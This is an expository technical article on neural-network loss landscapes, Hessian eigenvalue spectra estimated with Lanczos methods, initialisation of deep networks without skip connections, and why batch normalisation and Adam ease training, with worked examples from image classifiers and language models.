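To check whether their plots hid non-convexity, Li and colleagues mapped the ratio $|\lambda_{\min}/\lambda_{\max}|$ of the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the full Hessian at each point. They computed the eigenvalues with an iterative method that never builds the matrix. The ratio was close to zero in the smooth regions and large in the chaotic ones. For a DenseNet, a network with many more skip connections than a residual network, it stayed below 1% over a large area. Li and colleagues concluded that the plots had not missed any major non-convex features.

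The training loss can still fall substantially in some direction when the most negative Hessian eigenvalue is small in magnitude relative to the largest positive one. Böttcher and Wheeler found extreme eigenvalues of −16.4 and 5,007.9 in a trained 56-layer residual network, a ratio of 0.3%, and −109.1 and 1,937.5 in a 121-layer DenseNet, a ratio of 5.6%. Both solutions looked like minima when plotted in random planes. Plotting the DenseNet's loss along the eigenvectors of its two extreme eigenvalues revealed a point where the training loss was less than a tenth of its value at the supposed minimum. The test loss at that point was high, so following this direction would have improved the fit to the training data but harmed generalisation.

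Böttcher and Wheeler advise against using flatness in a random slice as a measure of generalisation. Hidden saddles are a good reason for caution, but they don't refute the correlation Li and colleagues observed. Average curvature might be related to test error even where a plot doesn't show the directions with exceptional curvature.

### Plotting the path of training

Random planes are even less suitable for showing the path of training. Two random directions in $n$ dimensions have an expected absolute cosine similarity of about $\sqrt{2/(\pi n)}$. For a 56-layer residual network with 855,770 weights, this is about 0.0009, so the training path almost vanishes when projected onto a random axis. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier plotted training paths using one random axis and the direction from the initial to the final weights. The random axis captured almost no movement, so the path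 looked misleadingly straight.

Li and colleagues plotted the path of training using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. They saved the weights after every epoch, subtracted the final weights from each set, and used the top two components as axes. Early in training, the paths crossed the contours of the loss at right angles, as gradient descent should. Later, with small batches and weight decay, the paths ran almost parallel to the contours and circled the solution until the learning rate dropped. The two components captured between 40% and 90% of the variation, which Li and colleagues took as a sign that wide, nearly convex regions draw training towards a solution.

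A path with no landscape under it can give the same numbers. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved that for a long random walk in very many dimensions, component $k$ captures a share

$$\rho_k=\frac{6}{\pi^2k^2}$$

of the variation. The first component accounts for 61% and the second for 15%, so two axes show about three quarters of a walk that is pure noise. The projected walk also forms a smooth curve. When they trained a linear classifier on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer residual network on ImageNet, the shares resembled those of a random walk with a steady drift. The 40–90% range is therefore poor evidence that the landscape guides training through a narrow set of directions.

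Another option is to plot along the gradient. Sullivan, Terry and colleagues (2022) did this in *Cliff Diving* for reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error to collect rewards. They plotted the average reward as a function of the weights, so higher is better. Many of their tasks had cliffs along the gradient, where the reward held steady or rose for a short distance and then collapsed. The reward usually changed much more slowly along filter-normalised random directions. Plots along random directions can therefore miss sharp drops in reward that a training step can run into.

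### Does the landscape explain the failure to train?

The plots show the surroundings of trained solutions, so they do not fully explain why the 156-layer network failed from the start. Li and colleagues' table also suggests that the shape of the landscape is only part of the explanation. Lowering the initial learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 cut the 56-layer plain network's training error from 6.49% to 0.70%, although both runs used the same architecture and data and therefore had the same landscape.

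Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, offer an explanation based on the first step of training. They compared the gradients that different inputs produce in a randomly initialised ReLU network. With batch normalisation, a typical input activates half the units in each layer, and a typical pair of inputs both activate a quarter of them. Half of the units active for one input are therefore also active for the other, so the share of its active paths that are common to both inputs halves with every layer. The correlation between the two gradients is $1/2^L$ after $L$ layers, or about one in a million after 20. The gradients neither vanish nor explode, but they point in unrelated directions and largely cancel when SGD averages them over a batch. In residual networks with batch normalisation, the correlation falls only as about $1/\sqrt L$.

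To test this, Balduzzi and colleagues changed the starting weights. They used units that output both the positive part of a number, $\rho(x)$, and the positive part of its negative, $\rho(-x)$. If the next layer applies starting weights $W$ to the first output and $-W$ to the second, the result is

$$W\rho(x)-W\rho(-x)=Wx,$$

so the network begins as a linear function, whose gradients don't shatter. It becomes nonlinear as soon as training changes the two blocks of weights differently. On CIFAR-10, plain networks with this initialisation trained at depths of up to 198 layers and performed about as well as residual networks. The same architecture with ordinary random weights got steadily worse with depth.

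In *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs*, Xiao, Bahri and colleagues (2018) ran an even cleaner comparison on a plain convolutional network of 4,000 layers, with tanh in place of ReLU and no batch normalisation. Starting from independent random weights, the network was still below 60% accuracy on MNIST after 90,000 steps. It reached 95% after 10,000 steps when it started from orthogonal weights, which preserve the length of the signal passing through each layer. The weights had the same variance in both cases. With a further refined initialisation, plain networks of 10,000 layers reached 82% test accuracy on CIFAR-10.

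Initialisation changes only where on the landscape training starts, so these experiments rule out the simple claim that deep plain networks fail to train because their landscapes are chaotic. They also contradict Li and colleagues' statement that skip connections are "necessary for training extremely deep networks". The experiments are consistent with a weaker claim, that standard initialisation puts a deep plain network in a region where gradients are uninformative. Li and colleagues proposed this themselves, and cited shattered gradients as the mechanism. It is more plausible that stacking many layers without skip connections causes both the jagged plots and the failed training than that the jaggedness causes the failure.

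Larger tasks have needed more than a new initialisation. *Deep Isometric Learning for Visual Recognition* (2020) trained plain networks on ImageNet only up to 34 layers. It reports 70.45% accuracy without skip connections or batch normalisation, using a modified activation function, special initialisation and a penalty that keeps each layer close to orthogonal.

Zhang, Botev and Martens (2022), in *Deep Learning without Shortcuts*, trace the difficulty to a loss of contrast between inputs. In a wide ReLU network with standard initialisation and no normalisation, a pair of inputs with cosine similarity $c$ leaves each layer with similarity

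$$C(c)=c+\frac1\pi\left(\sqrt{1-c^2}-c\arccos c\right).$$

The cosine similarity between two perpendicular inputs starts at 0 and reaches about 0.87 after ten layers and 0.99 after 50, where the network barely distinguishes them. Zhang and colleagues counteract this with a leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a constant instead of replacing them with zero. They choose the constant to keep the similarity from getting too close to 1 at the network's full depth. A 50-layer plain network built this way nearly matched its residual counterpart's accuracy on ImageNet.

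Ji, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2026) report in *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* that earlier methods for training transformers without skip connections worked poorly beyond 12 layers. They trained 24-layer language models of this kind by combining orthogonal initialisation, an optimiser that rescales whole weight matrices and an adjustment to attention that depends on depth. The models performed slightly worse than ordinary transformers at full precision, but lost much less accuracy when rounded to a few bits.

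Skip connections may do more than help with training. Xiao and colleagues found that the test accuracy of plain networks stopped improving beyond tens or hundreds of layers, although the networks still trained. They suspect that skip connections and batch normalisation also produce a better class of models.

### Basins in language models

Researchers now draw similar plots for language models, often to study how later training affects a finished model. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) shifted the weights of models with seven to eight billion parameters in random directions and measured the share of benchmark questions they still answered correctly. Scores stayed almost unchanged up to a certain distance and then collapsed. This flat region, or basin, was wider in larger models, while the scores of a model with half a billion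 parameters declined smoothly.

The basin's flat floor depends partly on how performance is measured. A benchmark marks each answer as right or wrong, so a small loss of confidence doesn't change the score. When Chen and colleagues used benchmarks based on the probabilities the models assign to text, which are closer to the training loss, the landscape was smooth and the sharp-edged basin disappeared. They argue that right-or-wrong scoring doesn't fully explain the flat floor, because inside the basin the models often rephrased their answers and still got them right.

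Chen and colleagues also addressed the problem of untested directions. They added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each weight of a seven-billion-weight Qwen model, and a statistical test gave 99% confidence that more than 90% of random directions left its score on a safety benchmark unchanged. Such a test cannot rule out rare bad directions. When they searched for the worst direction, every model abruptly lost all its abilities after a very short move.

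Real fine-tuning (further training on new data) fell between these extremes. The direction from the Qwen model to its developers' fine-tuned version looked much like a random one. Fine-tuning on a general set of instructions, which differed more from the original training data, gave a narrower basin. Ten steps of fine-tuning on harmful examples destroyed the model's safety behaviour but left its mathematics, coding and general knowledge intact.

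Chen and colleagues prove that a wide basin limits the damage from any fine-tuning, if one adds random noise to the weights and averages the score. Suppose the average score is 0.9 with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ on each weight. After fine-tuning moves the weights a distance $D$, the average is at least

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(0.9)-\frac{D}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For their example of $\sigma=0.003$, this guarantee falls to 0.5 at a distance of only 0.004. The random noise itself moves seven billion weights a total distance of about 250. The guarantee is so much weaker because it has to cover the worst direction, which random noise almost never finds.

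In a more practical test, they added noise to the weights of a GPT-2 model with 127 million weights throughout its initial training. The basin became wider, and the model lost less of its earlier ability during fine-tuning than a model trained normally.

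## The eigenvalues of the Hessian, from small classifiers to language models

A random slice through the landscape shows only a weighted average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, so it can miss a few extreme ones. The full set of eigenvalues, called the spectrum, includes them, but nobody can compute it directly for a large network. The Hessian of a model with 168 million weights has about 2.8 × 10¹⁶ entries and would fill more than 100 petabytes, so researchers estimate the spectrum without building the matrix.

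### Estimating a spectrum from matrix-vector products

The estimate needs only products of the Hessian with chosen vectors. The product $Hv$ is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move in the direction $v$, so two gradients are enough to approximate it:

$$Hv\approx\frac{\nabla L(w+\varepsilon v)-\nabla L(w-\varepsilon v)}{2\varepsilon}.$$

In the two-weight network at $(1,1)$, take $v=(1,0)$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$. The two gradients are $(0.01,\,0.0101)$ and $(-0.01,\,-0.0099)$, and the formula gives $(1,1)$, the first column of the Hessian. Automatic differentiation can also compute the product exactly, with about as much computation as a few gradients require.

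The Lanczos algorithm, published in 1950, turns a series of these products into a small matrix:

1. Choose a random vector $q_1$ of length one, called a probe.
2. Compute $z=Hq_j$ and record $\alpha_j=q_j^\top z$.
3. Subtract from $z$ its components along $q_1,\dots,q_j$. Record the length of the remainder as $\beta_j$, and divide the remainder by $\beta_j$ to get $q_{j+1}$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are $m$ values of $\alpha$. The number $m$ is the depth.
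5. Build an $m\times m$ matrix with the $\alpha$ values on the diagonal, the $\beta$ values directly above and below it, and zeros elsewhere.
6. Compute this matrix's eigenvalues $\vartheta_i$. For each one, square the first entry of its unit-length eigenvector to get a weight $\omega_i$.

The values $\vartheta_i$ approximate eigenvalues of the Hessian, and $\omega_i$ estimates the share of all eigenvalues that lie near $\vartheta_i$. To see why, let $u_k$ be the Hessian's eigenvectors, $N$ their number and $g$ any smooth function. Then

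$$\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^N g(\lambda_k)\;\approx\;\sum_{k=1}^N (q_1^\top u_k)^2\,g(\lambda_k)\;\approx\;\sum_{i=1}^m\omega_i\,g(\vartheta_i).$$

The first step works because the squared component of a random probe along each eigenvector averages $1/N$. The second step is Gaussian quadrature, which replaces a sum of millions of terms with a weighted sum of $m$ terms at well-chosen points. The result is exact if $g$ is a polynomial of degree $2m-1$ or less.

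Suppose a million-weight network has ten eigenvalues of 100 and the rest are zero. With only two distinct eigenvalues, Lanczos finds both exactly in two steps. The estimated fraction of eigenvalues at 100 should be 0.00001, but with one probe it is typically off by about 45%, so the estimated count might be six or fourteen instead of ten.

### What depth and the number of probes do

More probes reduce this chance error. With $k$ probes, the relative error in the estimated size of a group of $g$ eigenvalues is about $\sqrt{2/(gk)}$. Ten probes would cut the 45% error in the example to 14%. For a group of 10,000 eigenvalues, the error is only 1.4% with a single probe.

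Quadrature depth determines how finely the method separates eigenvalues. Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019), in *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density*, checked this on a network with 15,910 weights, small enough for them to compute its exact spectrum. They smoothed each eigenvalue into a narrow bell curve with a standard deviation of about 0.003. At depth 80, the quadrature error was about $10^{-14}$, the limit of double-precision arithmetic. On an 18-layer residual network trained on ImageNet, a single probe took about half as long as training the network.

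The smoothing hides any structure among eigenvalues much smaller than 0.003. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (Meterez, Nair and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule of thumb that a probe of depth $m$ resolves eigenvalues down to about $\lambda_1/m^2$, where $\lambda_1$ is the top eigenvalue. Depth 90 therefore resolves eigenvalues about 8,000 times smaller than the top one, and depth 1,200 about 1.4 million times smaller.

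Great depth also takes a lot of memory. In exact arithmetic, step 3 needs only the two most recent vectors, because $z$ is already perpendicular to the earlier ones. Rounding errors gradually destroy this property, and the algorithm then returns "ghost" copies of eigenvalues it has already found. When Meterez and colleagues used only the two most recent vectors, accuracy failed at around depth 100, regardless of numerical precision. They therefore stored all 1,200 vectors, about 750 gigabytes spread over 16 GPUs, and repeatedly removed any overlap between them.

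### The Gauss–Newton matrix and the remainder

Some of the Hessian's curvature comes from the penalty $\ell$ and some from the network itself. For one example and a network with a single output $f$, the gradient of the penalty is $\ell'(f)\nabla f$. Differentiating again and averaging over the $n$ examples gives

$$H=\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell_i''\,\nabla f_i\,\nabla f_i^\top}_{G}\;+\;\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell_i'\,\nabla^2 f_i}_{R}.$$

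$G$ is the Gauss–Newton matrix. If the network were linear in its weights, $\nabla^2 f$ would be zero and $G$ would be the whole Hessian. In any direction $d$, its curvature is

$$d^\top G\,d=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell_i''\,(\nabla f_i^\top d)^2\ge 0,$$

because squared error and cross-entropy are convex in the output, which makes $\ell''$ non-negative. $G$ therefore has no negative eigenvalues, and the Hessian can have them only because of the remainder $R$. The same argument works for several outputs, with a matrix of second derivatives in place of $\ell''$.

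In the two-weight network $f=ab$, the two parts are

$$G=\begin{pmatrix}b^2&ab\\ab&a^2\end{pmatrix},\qquad R=(ab-1)\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

At the saddle point at the origin, $G$ is zero, so the Hessian equals $R$ and has eigenvalues 1 and −1. Along the valley $ab=1$, the network fits its one example exactly, so $R$ is zero and the Hessian equals $G$.

The formula for $G$ also implies that most eigenvalues are zero in a network with many more weights than examples. Each example adds curvature in only one direction, so with $N$ weights and $n$ examples, at least $N-n$ of $G$'s eigenvalues are zero. Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*, used this argument to explain the flatness they had measured. They expected $R$ to matter little late in training, provided that the errors $\ell'$ and the curvatures $\nabla^2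 f$ are uncorrelated.

### One large eigenvalue per class

Sagun and colleagues computed the exact Hessians of networks with a few thousand weights. Nearly all the eigenvalues formed a bulk near zero, with a few much larger outliers. When they trained a network with two hidden layers of 30 units to separate 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 clusters of random points, the number of outliers matched the number of clusters every time. Enlarging a network while keeping its data fixed added eigenvalues to the bulk but didn't change the outliers.

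Ghorbani and colleagues found the same general shape in networks with up to tens of millions of weights, where more than 99.99% of the eigenvalues were close to zero. In a 32-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, large negative eigenvalues dominated at the start of training but disappeared within 400 steps. On ImageNet, which the network could not fit perfectly, the negative eigenvalues at the end of training were still nearly as large in total magnitude as the positive ones. The outliers were far less prominent in networks with batch normalisation.

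One of their results contradicts the skip-connection plots of Li and colleagues. Removing the skip connections from the 32-layer network moved all the eigenvalues closer to zero, so the plain network had the smoother landscape by this measure. The comparison didn't use filter normalisation, so a difference in weight size may explain some of the disagreement.

Why should classes produce outliers? For cross-entropy, the Gauss–Newton matrix is

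$$G=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_{c}p_{i,c}\;g_{i,c}\,g_{i,c}^\top,$$

where $p_{i,c}$ is the probability the network gives to class $c$ on example $i$, and $g_{i,c}$ is the gradient the example would produce if $c$ were its label. Examples of the same class tend to produce similar gradients. Suppose, as a simplification, that there is one gradient per example and ten equally common classes. Each gradient is the sum of a class average of length 1, perpendicular to the other class averages, and random variation of length 1 spread evenly over 10,000 directions. With plenty of examples, the class averages produce ten eigenvalues of about 0.1, while the variation produces thousands of about 0.0001.

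*Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* (Papyan, 2020) describes a finer pattern for $C$ classes. The average of all the gradients $g_{i,c}$ produces the largest outlier, and the differences between class averages produce another $C-1$. Grouping the gradients by both true and hypothetical label gives $C(C-1)$ smaller outliers, which may merge into a separate small bulk. Variation within these groups produces the main bulk. Papyan tested each explanation by subtracting the corresponding part of the matrix and recomputing the spectrum, and the matching feature disappeared each time. This is stronger evidence than matching outlier counts, because it identifies the part of the matrix that produces each feature.

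### Depth and labels in linear networks

Class structure isn't the only possible source of a split spectrum. Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Data*, studied networks of $L$ layers without nonlinearities, trained on squared error. They chose inputs that vary equally in all directions and a target that uses $r$ of those directions equally strongly. With suitably balanced starting weights, the Hessian at the end of training has

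- $r^2$ eigenvalues equal to $L$;
- $(d_{\text{in}}+d_{\text{out}}-2r)\,r$ eigenvalues equal to 1, where $d_{\text{in}}$ and $d_{\text{out}}$ are the numbers of inputs and outputs;
- zeros everywhere else.

The factor $L$ arises because, when an input direction and an output direction are both in use, every layer can alter the connection between them, and the layers' contributions to the curvature add up. If only one direction is in use, only the first or the last layer can alter it. In a simulation with 10 inputs, 16 outputs, $r=4$ and three layers, the two groups had 16 and 72 eigenvalues, and those in the first group were about 3 times as large. The ratio also followed the depth in tanh networks of two to seven layers.

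The split in this example also depends on the data. If the target uses every input and output direction, so that $r=d_{\text{in}}=d_{\text{out}}$, the second group is empty and the split disappears. Depth sets the size of the gap, and the target determines which eigenvalues fall on each side of it. In networks of ordinary depth, a factor equal to the depth is also far too small to explain outliers thousands of times larger than the bulk.

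Singh, Monzio Compagnoni and Orvieto (2026), in *How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data*, derive the effect of the labels on similar linear networks. If a classifier trained on squared error fits its data exactly, the top eigenvalue is

$$\lambda_1=L\,s^{1/L}\,\alpha^{\,1-1/L},$$

where $s$ is the mean squared size of the inputs in each direction and $\alpha$ is the share of examples in the largest class. With two layers, $s=1$ and ten equally common classes, $\lambda_1$ is 0.63. If one class makes up half the data, it rises to 1.41, even though the task has arguably become easier.

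Singh and colleagues then dropped their assumptions to see which ones mattered. The top eigenvalue still rose with the largest class's share when they used ordinary starting weights, and roughly did so in tanh networks. The relationship broke down when they used raw images instead of inputs that vary equally in all directions. On raw images, the top eigenvalue was also close to a lower bound that lacks the factor $L$, so the effect of depth that Deng and colleagues describe may be much weaker on real data.

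### Language models

A language model is also a classifier. It predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, and each token in its vocabulary is a class. Meterez and colleagues trained a transformer with 168 million weights on three billion tokens, using Adam and a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens. (They give its size as 150 million parameters, which excludes the layers that convert tokens to vectors and back.) They used batches of 1, 64 and 1,024 text sequences. At 10%, 50% and 100% of training, they estimated the spectra of the Hessian and the Gauss–Newton matrix, each with and without Adam's rescaling of the weights.

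At batch sizes 1 and 64, the spectrum split into a head and a tail at about the 8,192nd eigenvalue, which matches the vocabulary size. The head's eigenvectors lay mostly in the unembedding layer, which turns the model's final internal state into one score per token. In image classifiers, the number of outliers matches the number of classes, and this pattern seems to carry over to thousands of classes. At batch size 1,024, the split disappeared. Meterez and colleagues suggest that Adam's rescaling fully cancels this part of the curvature when gradients are nearly noise-free, but only partly cancels it when batches are small.

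In the tail, the eigenvalues follow a power law, $\lambda_i\propto i^{-\alpha}$, where $i$ is an eigenvalue's rank and $\alpha$ is now an exponent. The fitted exponent is about 0.96 for the Gauss–Newton matrix and 0.65 for the Hessian, so a tenfold increase in rank makes the eigenvalue about 9 times smaller for the Gauss–Newton matrix and 4.5 times smaller for the Hessian. Changing the batch size or applying Adam's rescaling raised or lowered the whole tail but left its shape unchanged. The match was closest for the Gauss–Newton matrix, between ranks 100,000 and 10 million. The tail's eigenvectors were spread over all types of layer, roughly in proportion to the number of weights in each. These results come from one architecture and one model size, so we don't yet know whether larger models have the same exponents.

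The Hessian also had large negative eigenvalues. After Adam's rescaling, they were as large in magnitude as the positive ones at batch size 64 and considerably larger at 1,024. Their eigenvectors lay almost entirely in the first of the two weight matrices in each transformer block's feed-forward part. Meterez and colleagues suspect the cause is nearly dead neurons, which are active for very few inputs. Such a neuron's gradients are almost always zero, so Adam's divisor for its weights shrinks towards zero. Dividing by 0.001, for example, turns a curvature of −0.01 into −10. If they are right, the size of these eigenvalues comes more from Adam's rescaling than from the loss itself. Negative curvature itself seems to be common, since Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, found it throughout the training of language models with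 up to 1.7 billion weights.

The largest model with a published spectrum is OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion weights. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, made this possible by computing each Hessian-vector product from two ordinary gradient passes, without gathering the weights on one machine. The size of the model limited them to ten Lanczos steps with no correction for lost orthogonality. The rule of thumb shows how much less detail this gives:

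| Study | Weights in the largest model | Depth | Smallest resolvable eigenvalue, relative to the top one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghorbani and colleagues | Tens of millions | 90 | 1/8,100 |
| Meterez and colleagues | 168 million | 1,200 | 1/1,440,000 |
| Granziol and Juarev | 120 billion | 10 | 1/100 |

Ten Lanczos steps give at most ten distinct values, so this estimate can show extreme eigenvalues but not a power-law tail. Negative eigenvalues reduce the resolution further, because Lanczos resolves both ends of the spectrum before the middle. Granziol and Juarev found very large negative eigenvalues and concluded that the model had not memorised the test text, since moving the weights in some directions would still reduce its loss steeply. They call the plot "only indicative" because they don't know what data OpenAI used for training.

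The step size $\varepsilon$ in the Hessian-vector product is another source of error. Rounding errors dominate the difference between the two gradients if the step is too small, and the gradient no longer changes in proportion to the step if it is too large. On a model with 160 million weights, Granziol and Juarev saw clear outliers for $\varepsilon$ between 0.0001 and 0.001, but the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix at 0.00001 and at 0.01. For the 120-billion-weight model they used 0.0001, the lower end of the range that had worked on the smaller one.

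They also tested whether curvature can be treated separately in each layer, as many methods for compressing and optimising models assume. They multiplied the Hessian of a 28-layer model by a random vector and took the part of the result for one layer. Then they set the vector to zero in all the other layers and repeated the calculation. Without interactions between layers, the two results would be identical, but their average cosine similarity was only 0.31. If every layer interacted as strongly with each other layer as with itself, the similarity would be about $1/\sqrt{28}\approx0.19$. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Why Transformers Need Adam* that curvature also differs greatly from one part of a transformer to another.

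### Why a spread-out spectrum slows training

Consider a loss with two eigenvalues, 100 and 1:

$$L(x,y)=\tfrac12(100x^2+y^2).$$

Each step of gradient descent multiplies $x$ by $1-100\eta$ and $y$ by $1-\eta$. If the learning rate $\eta$ exceeds 0.02, the first factor is below −1 and $x$ grows without limit. With $\eta=0.01$, $x$ reaches zero in one step, but $y$ shrinks by only 1% per step and takes 458 steps to fall to a hundredth of its starting value. With $\eta=2/101$, the best fixed learning rate, $x$ and $y$ shrink at the same rate and both take about 230 steps to do the same. If both eigenvalues were 1, or both were 100, a single step with the right learning rate would reach the minimum.

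The condition number is the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest positive one, and a problem is ill-conditioned when this ratio is large. The gradient is then a poor guide to the direction of the minimum. At $(1,1)$ the gradient is $(100,1)$, which points within 0.6 degrees of the $x$ axis, although the line to the minimum is at 45 degrees to that axis.

Flat directions would do no harm if they contributed little to the loss, but in real networks they contribute a lot. In a 32-layer residual network without batch normalisation, Ghorbani and colleagues found that eigenvalues close to zero still made up almost half the total magnitude of the spectrum. Meterez and colleagues measured the contribution more directly. For a quadratic with a minimum, the loss that training can still remove along eigenvector $u_i$ is

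$$\frac{(u_i^\top\nabla L)^2}{2\lambda_i}.$$

They started a Lanczos probe from the gradient instead of a random vector, which reveals how the gradient is distributed over the eigenvectors. For the Gauss–Newton matrix, the loss removable along the $i$-th eigenvector fell only as about $i^{-0.1}$ to $i^{-0.2}$ in the part of the tail they could resolve. If an exponent of 0.15 held for the whole spectrum, the steepest 1% of directions would account for about 2% of the removable loss. The quadratic approximation is reasonable here because, late in training, it predicted the model's actual loss well for up to a tenth of the run.

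The top eigenvalue alone is a poor predictor of how fast a network will train. Ghorbani and colleagues compared two networks that differed only in how batch normalisation computed its averages. The networks had about the same top eigenvalue throughout training, but one trained much more slowly, and its spectrum had more pronounced outliers.

One can estimate how much ill-conditioning slows training by removing it. An optimiser that divides the step along each eigenvector by its eigenvalue solves the two-eigenvalue problem in one step. *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs* (Abreu, Vyas and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to transformers with up to 150 million weights, using the full Gauss–Newton matrix. In a talk on this work, *Adam, Gauss–Newton, and What's Left on the Table for Second-Order Preconditioning*, Kakade says it reduced the number of training steps by more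 than a factor of five compared with strong existing methods. Each step requires far more computation, so the figure indicates the room for improvement, not the time one would save in practice.

A version that treated each layer separately also saved more than a factor of five. This limits how much the interactions between layers that Granziol and Juarev found matter in practice. The two results are compatible because Granziol and Juarev's test used the whole Hessian and random directions, while an optimiser needs accurate curvature only in the directions that reduce the loss.

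### Why the spectrum doesn't settle generalisation

The eigenvalues describe the training loss at one setting of the weights. They can change while the network's function stays the same, as they do along the valley of the two-weight network.

The Hessian's eigenvalues also depend on how confident the network is. If a two-class network gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 on every training example, the factor $\ell''$ in the Gauss–Newton matrix is $0.9\times0.1=0.09$. Doubling the final layer's weights and biases doubles every score, which raises the probability to 0.988 and lowers $\ell''$ to 0.012. The outputs also become twice as sensitive to the earlier layers' weights, which multiplies the curvature there by four. Since $4\times0.012=0.048$, the curvature in those layers still falls to about half its original value. The landscape is now flatter in every layer, but the network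 puts every new example in the same class as before.

The task largely determines the number of outlier eigenvalues, so we can't use that number to tell good solutions from bad ones either. Sagun and colleagues found as many outliers after training with large batches as with small ones, although the large-batch outliers were bigger. They also doubted that small-batch and large-batch solutions lie in separate wide and narrow basins. In one example, the loss stayed low along a straight line between a small-batch and a large-batch solution of different quality.

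The ratio of the outliers to the bulk is more promising, because it doesn't change when all the eigenvalues are scaled by the same factor. Papyan proved that this ratio predicts misclassification in multinomial logistic regression, a classifier with a single layer of weights. In that model, large outliers mean that the class averages are far apart, and a small bulk means that examples stay close to their own class average, so the classes overlap less. In deep networks, Papyan found that the class averages of the units' outputs stand out more from the bulk in later layers, where the classes are easier to separate. However, test error also depends on how well new examples follow the class structure of the training data, which the ratio cannot measure because it is computed from the training Hessian.

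## Why batch normalisation and Adam make training easier

The Hessian's spectrum is more useful for explaining why networks are hard to train. Batch normalisation and Adam are standard remedies for networks that plain SGD trains badly, and researchers have used curvature to explain why both work.

### What batch normalisation does

Take one unit and a batch of $m$ examples, for which the unit's weighted sums are $y_1,\dots,y_m$. Batch normalisation subtracts their mean $\mu$ and divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$. It then applies a scale $\gamma$ and a shift $\beta$, which training adjusts like any other weights:

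$$\hat y_i=\frac{y_i-\mu}{\sigma},\qquad z_i=\gamma\,\hat y_i+\beta.$$

Batch normalisation converts a unit's sums of 2, 4, 6 and 8, which have mean 5 and standard deviation 2.24, to −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Doubling all the unit's incoming weights doubles the sums, their mean and their standard deviation, so the normalised values don't change.

Ioffe and Szegedy, who introduced batch normalisation in 2015, thought it worked by keeping the distribution of each layer's inputs stable. Every update to the lower layers changes the distribution of inputs to the layers above, an effect they called internal covariate shift.

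Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, tested whether batch normalisation helps by stabilising the layers' inputs. They trained a VGG network on CIFAR-10 with batch normalisation and added random noise to every normalised value, changing the noise's mean and variance at each step. This made the layers' inputs less stable than in a network without normalisation, but the noisy network trained almost as well as one with ordinary batch normalisation and much better than the unnormalised one. The same noise prevented the unnormalised network from training at all.

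They also measured how much a layer's gradient changes when an update alters the layers below it. Batch normalisation often increased this change. In a 25-layer linear network without batch normalisation, the gradients before and after such an update were nearly identical. Adding it made them almost uncorrelated, yet the network trained far better. Batch normalisation evidently does not work by keeping layer inputs stable.

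### Smoothness along a training step

Santurkar and colleagues proposed that batch normalisation makes the landscape smoother. At various points in training, they moved the weights along the gradient direction by up to 0.4 times the gradient and recorded how the loss and the gradient changed. Without normalisation, the loss varied widely along this line, especially early in training, and the gradient changed up to about 100 times as much as it did with normalisation. When the gradient stays accurate over a longer distance, training can use a larger learning rate. Normalisation methods that divide by other measures of the values' size gave similar smoothing and training speed.

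Their main theorem compares two networks that are identical except for one added batch-normalisation step. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to a unit's $m$ outputs without normalisation, and $\hat g$ the gradient with it. Then

$$\|\hat g\|^2\le\frac{\gamma^2}{\sigma^2}\left(\|g\|^2-\frac1m(\mathbf 1^\top g)^2-\frac1m(\hat y^\top g)^2\right),$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of ones. The first subtracted term is the part of the gradient that would raise or lower all the outputs together. The second is the part that would stretch them away from their mean. Normalisation undoes both kinds of change, so neither can affect the loss. In the batch of four above, the gradient $(1,0,0,0)$ has a squared length of 1. The two terms remove 0.25 and 0.45, which leaves 0.30 before the factor $\gamma^2/\sigma^2$. That factor can also enlarge the gradient, if $\gamma$ is greater than $\sigma$.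 A second theorem gives a similar bound on the curvature along the gradient, under mild extra conditions.

These bounds cover one layer at a time. Ghorbani and colleagues object that they therefore limit only the diagonal blocks of the Hessian, which does little to limit its top eigenvalue. For example, in the two-weight network $f(x)=abx$ at $(1,1)$, each weight on its own has curvature 1, but the top eigenvalue is 2 because changes to the two weights reinforce each other. With 30 such layers, the top eigenvalue could be 30.

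### Outliers and depth

Rescaling the weights can also make the landscape look smoother without making the task easier. Doubling the weights entering a normalised layer leaves the network's output unchanged, but halves the gradient for those weights and reduces their curvature to a quarter. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore used a measure that ignores overall scale, the ratio $\lambda_1/\lambda_K$ of the largest eigenvalue to the $K$-th largest, where $K$ is the number of classes. In a 32-layer residual network, this ratio was consistently higher without batch normalisation. The outlier eigenvalues were also larger without it in a VGG network on CIFAR-10 and an 18-layer residual network on ImageNet.

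Outlier eigenvalues of the Hessian limit the learning rate, and their eigenvectors also dominate the gradient. In the 32-layer network without normalisation, almost all of the gradient lay in the space spanned by the top ten eigenvectors, and it was nearly perpendicular to the direction towards the final weights. With normalisation, the gradient was less concentrated in that space and pointed more towards the final weights.

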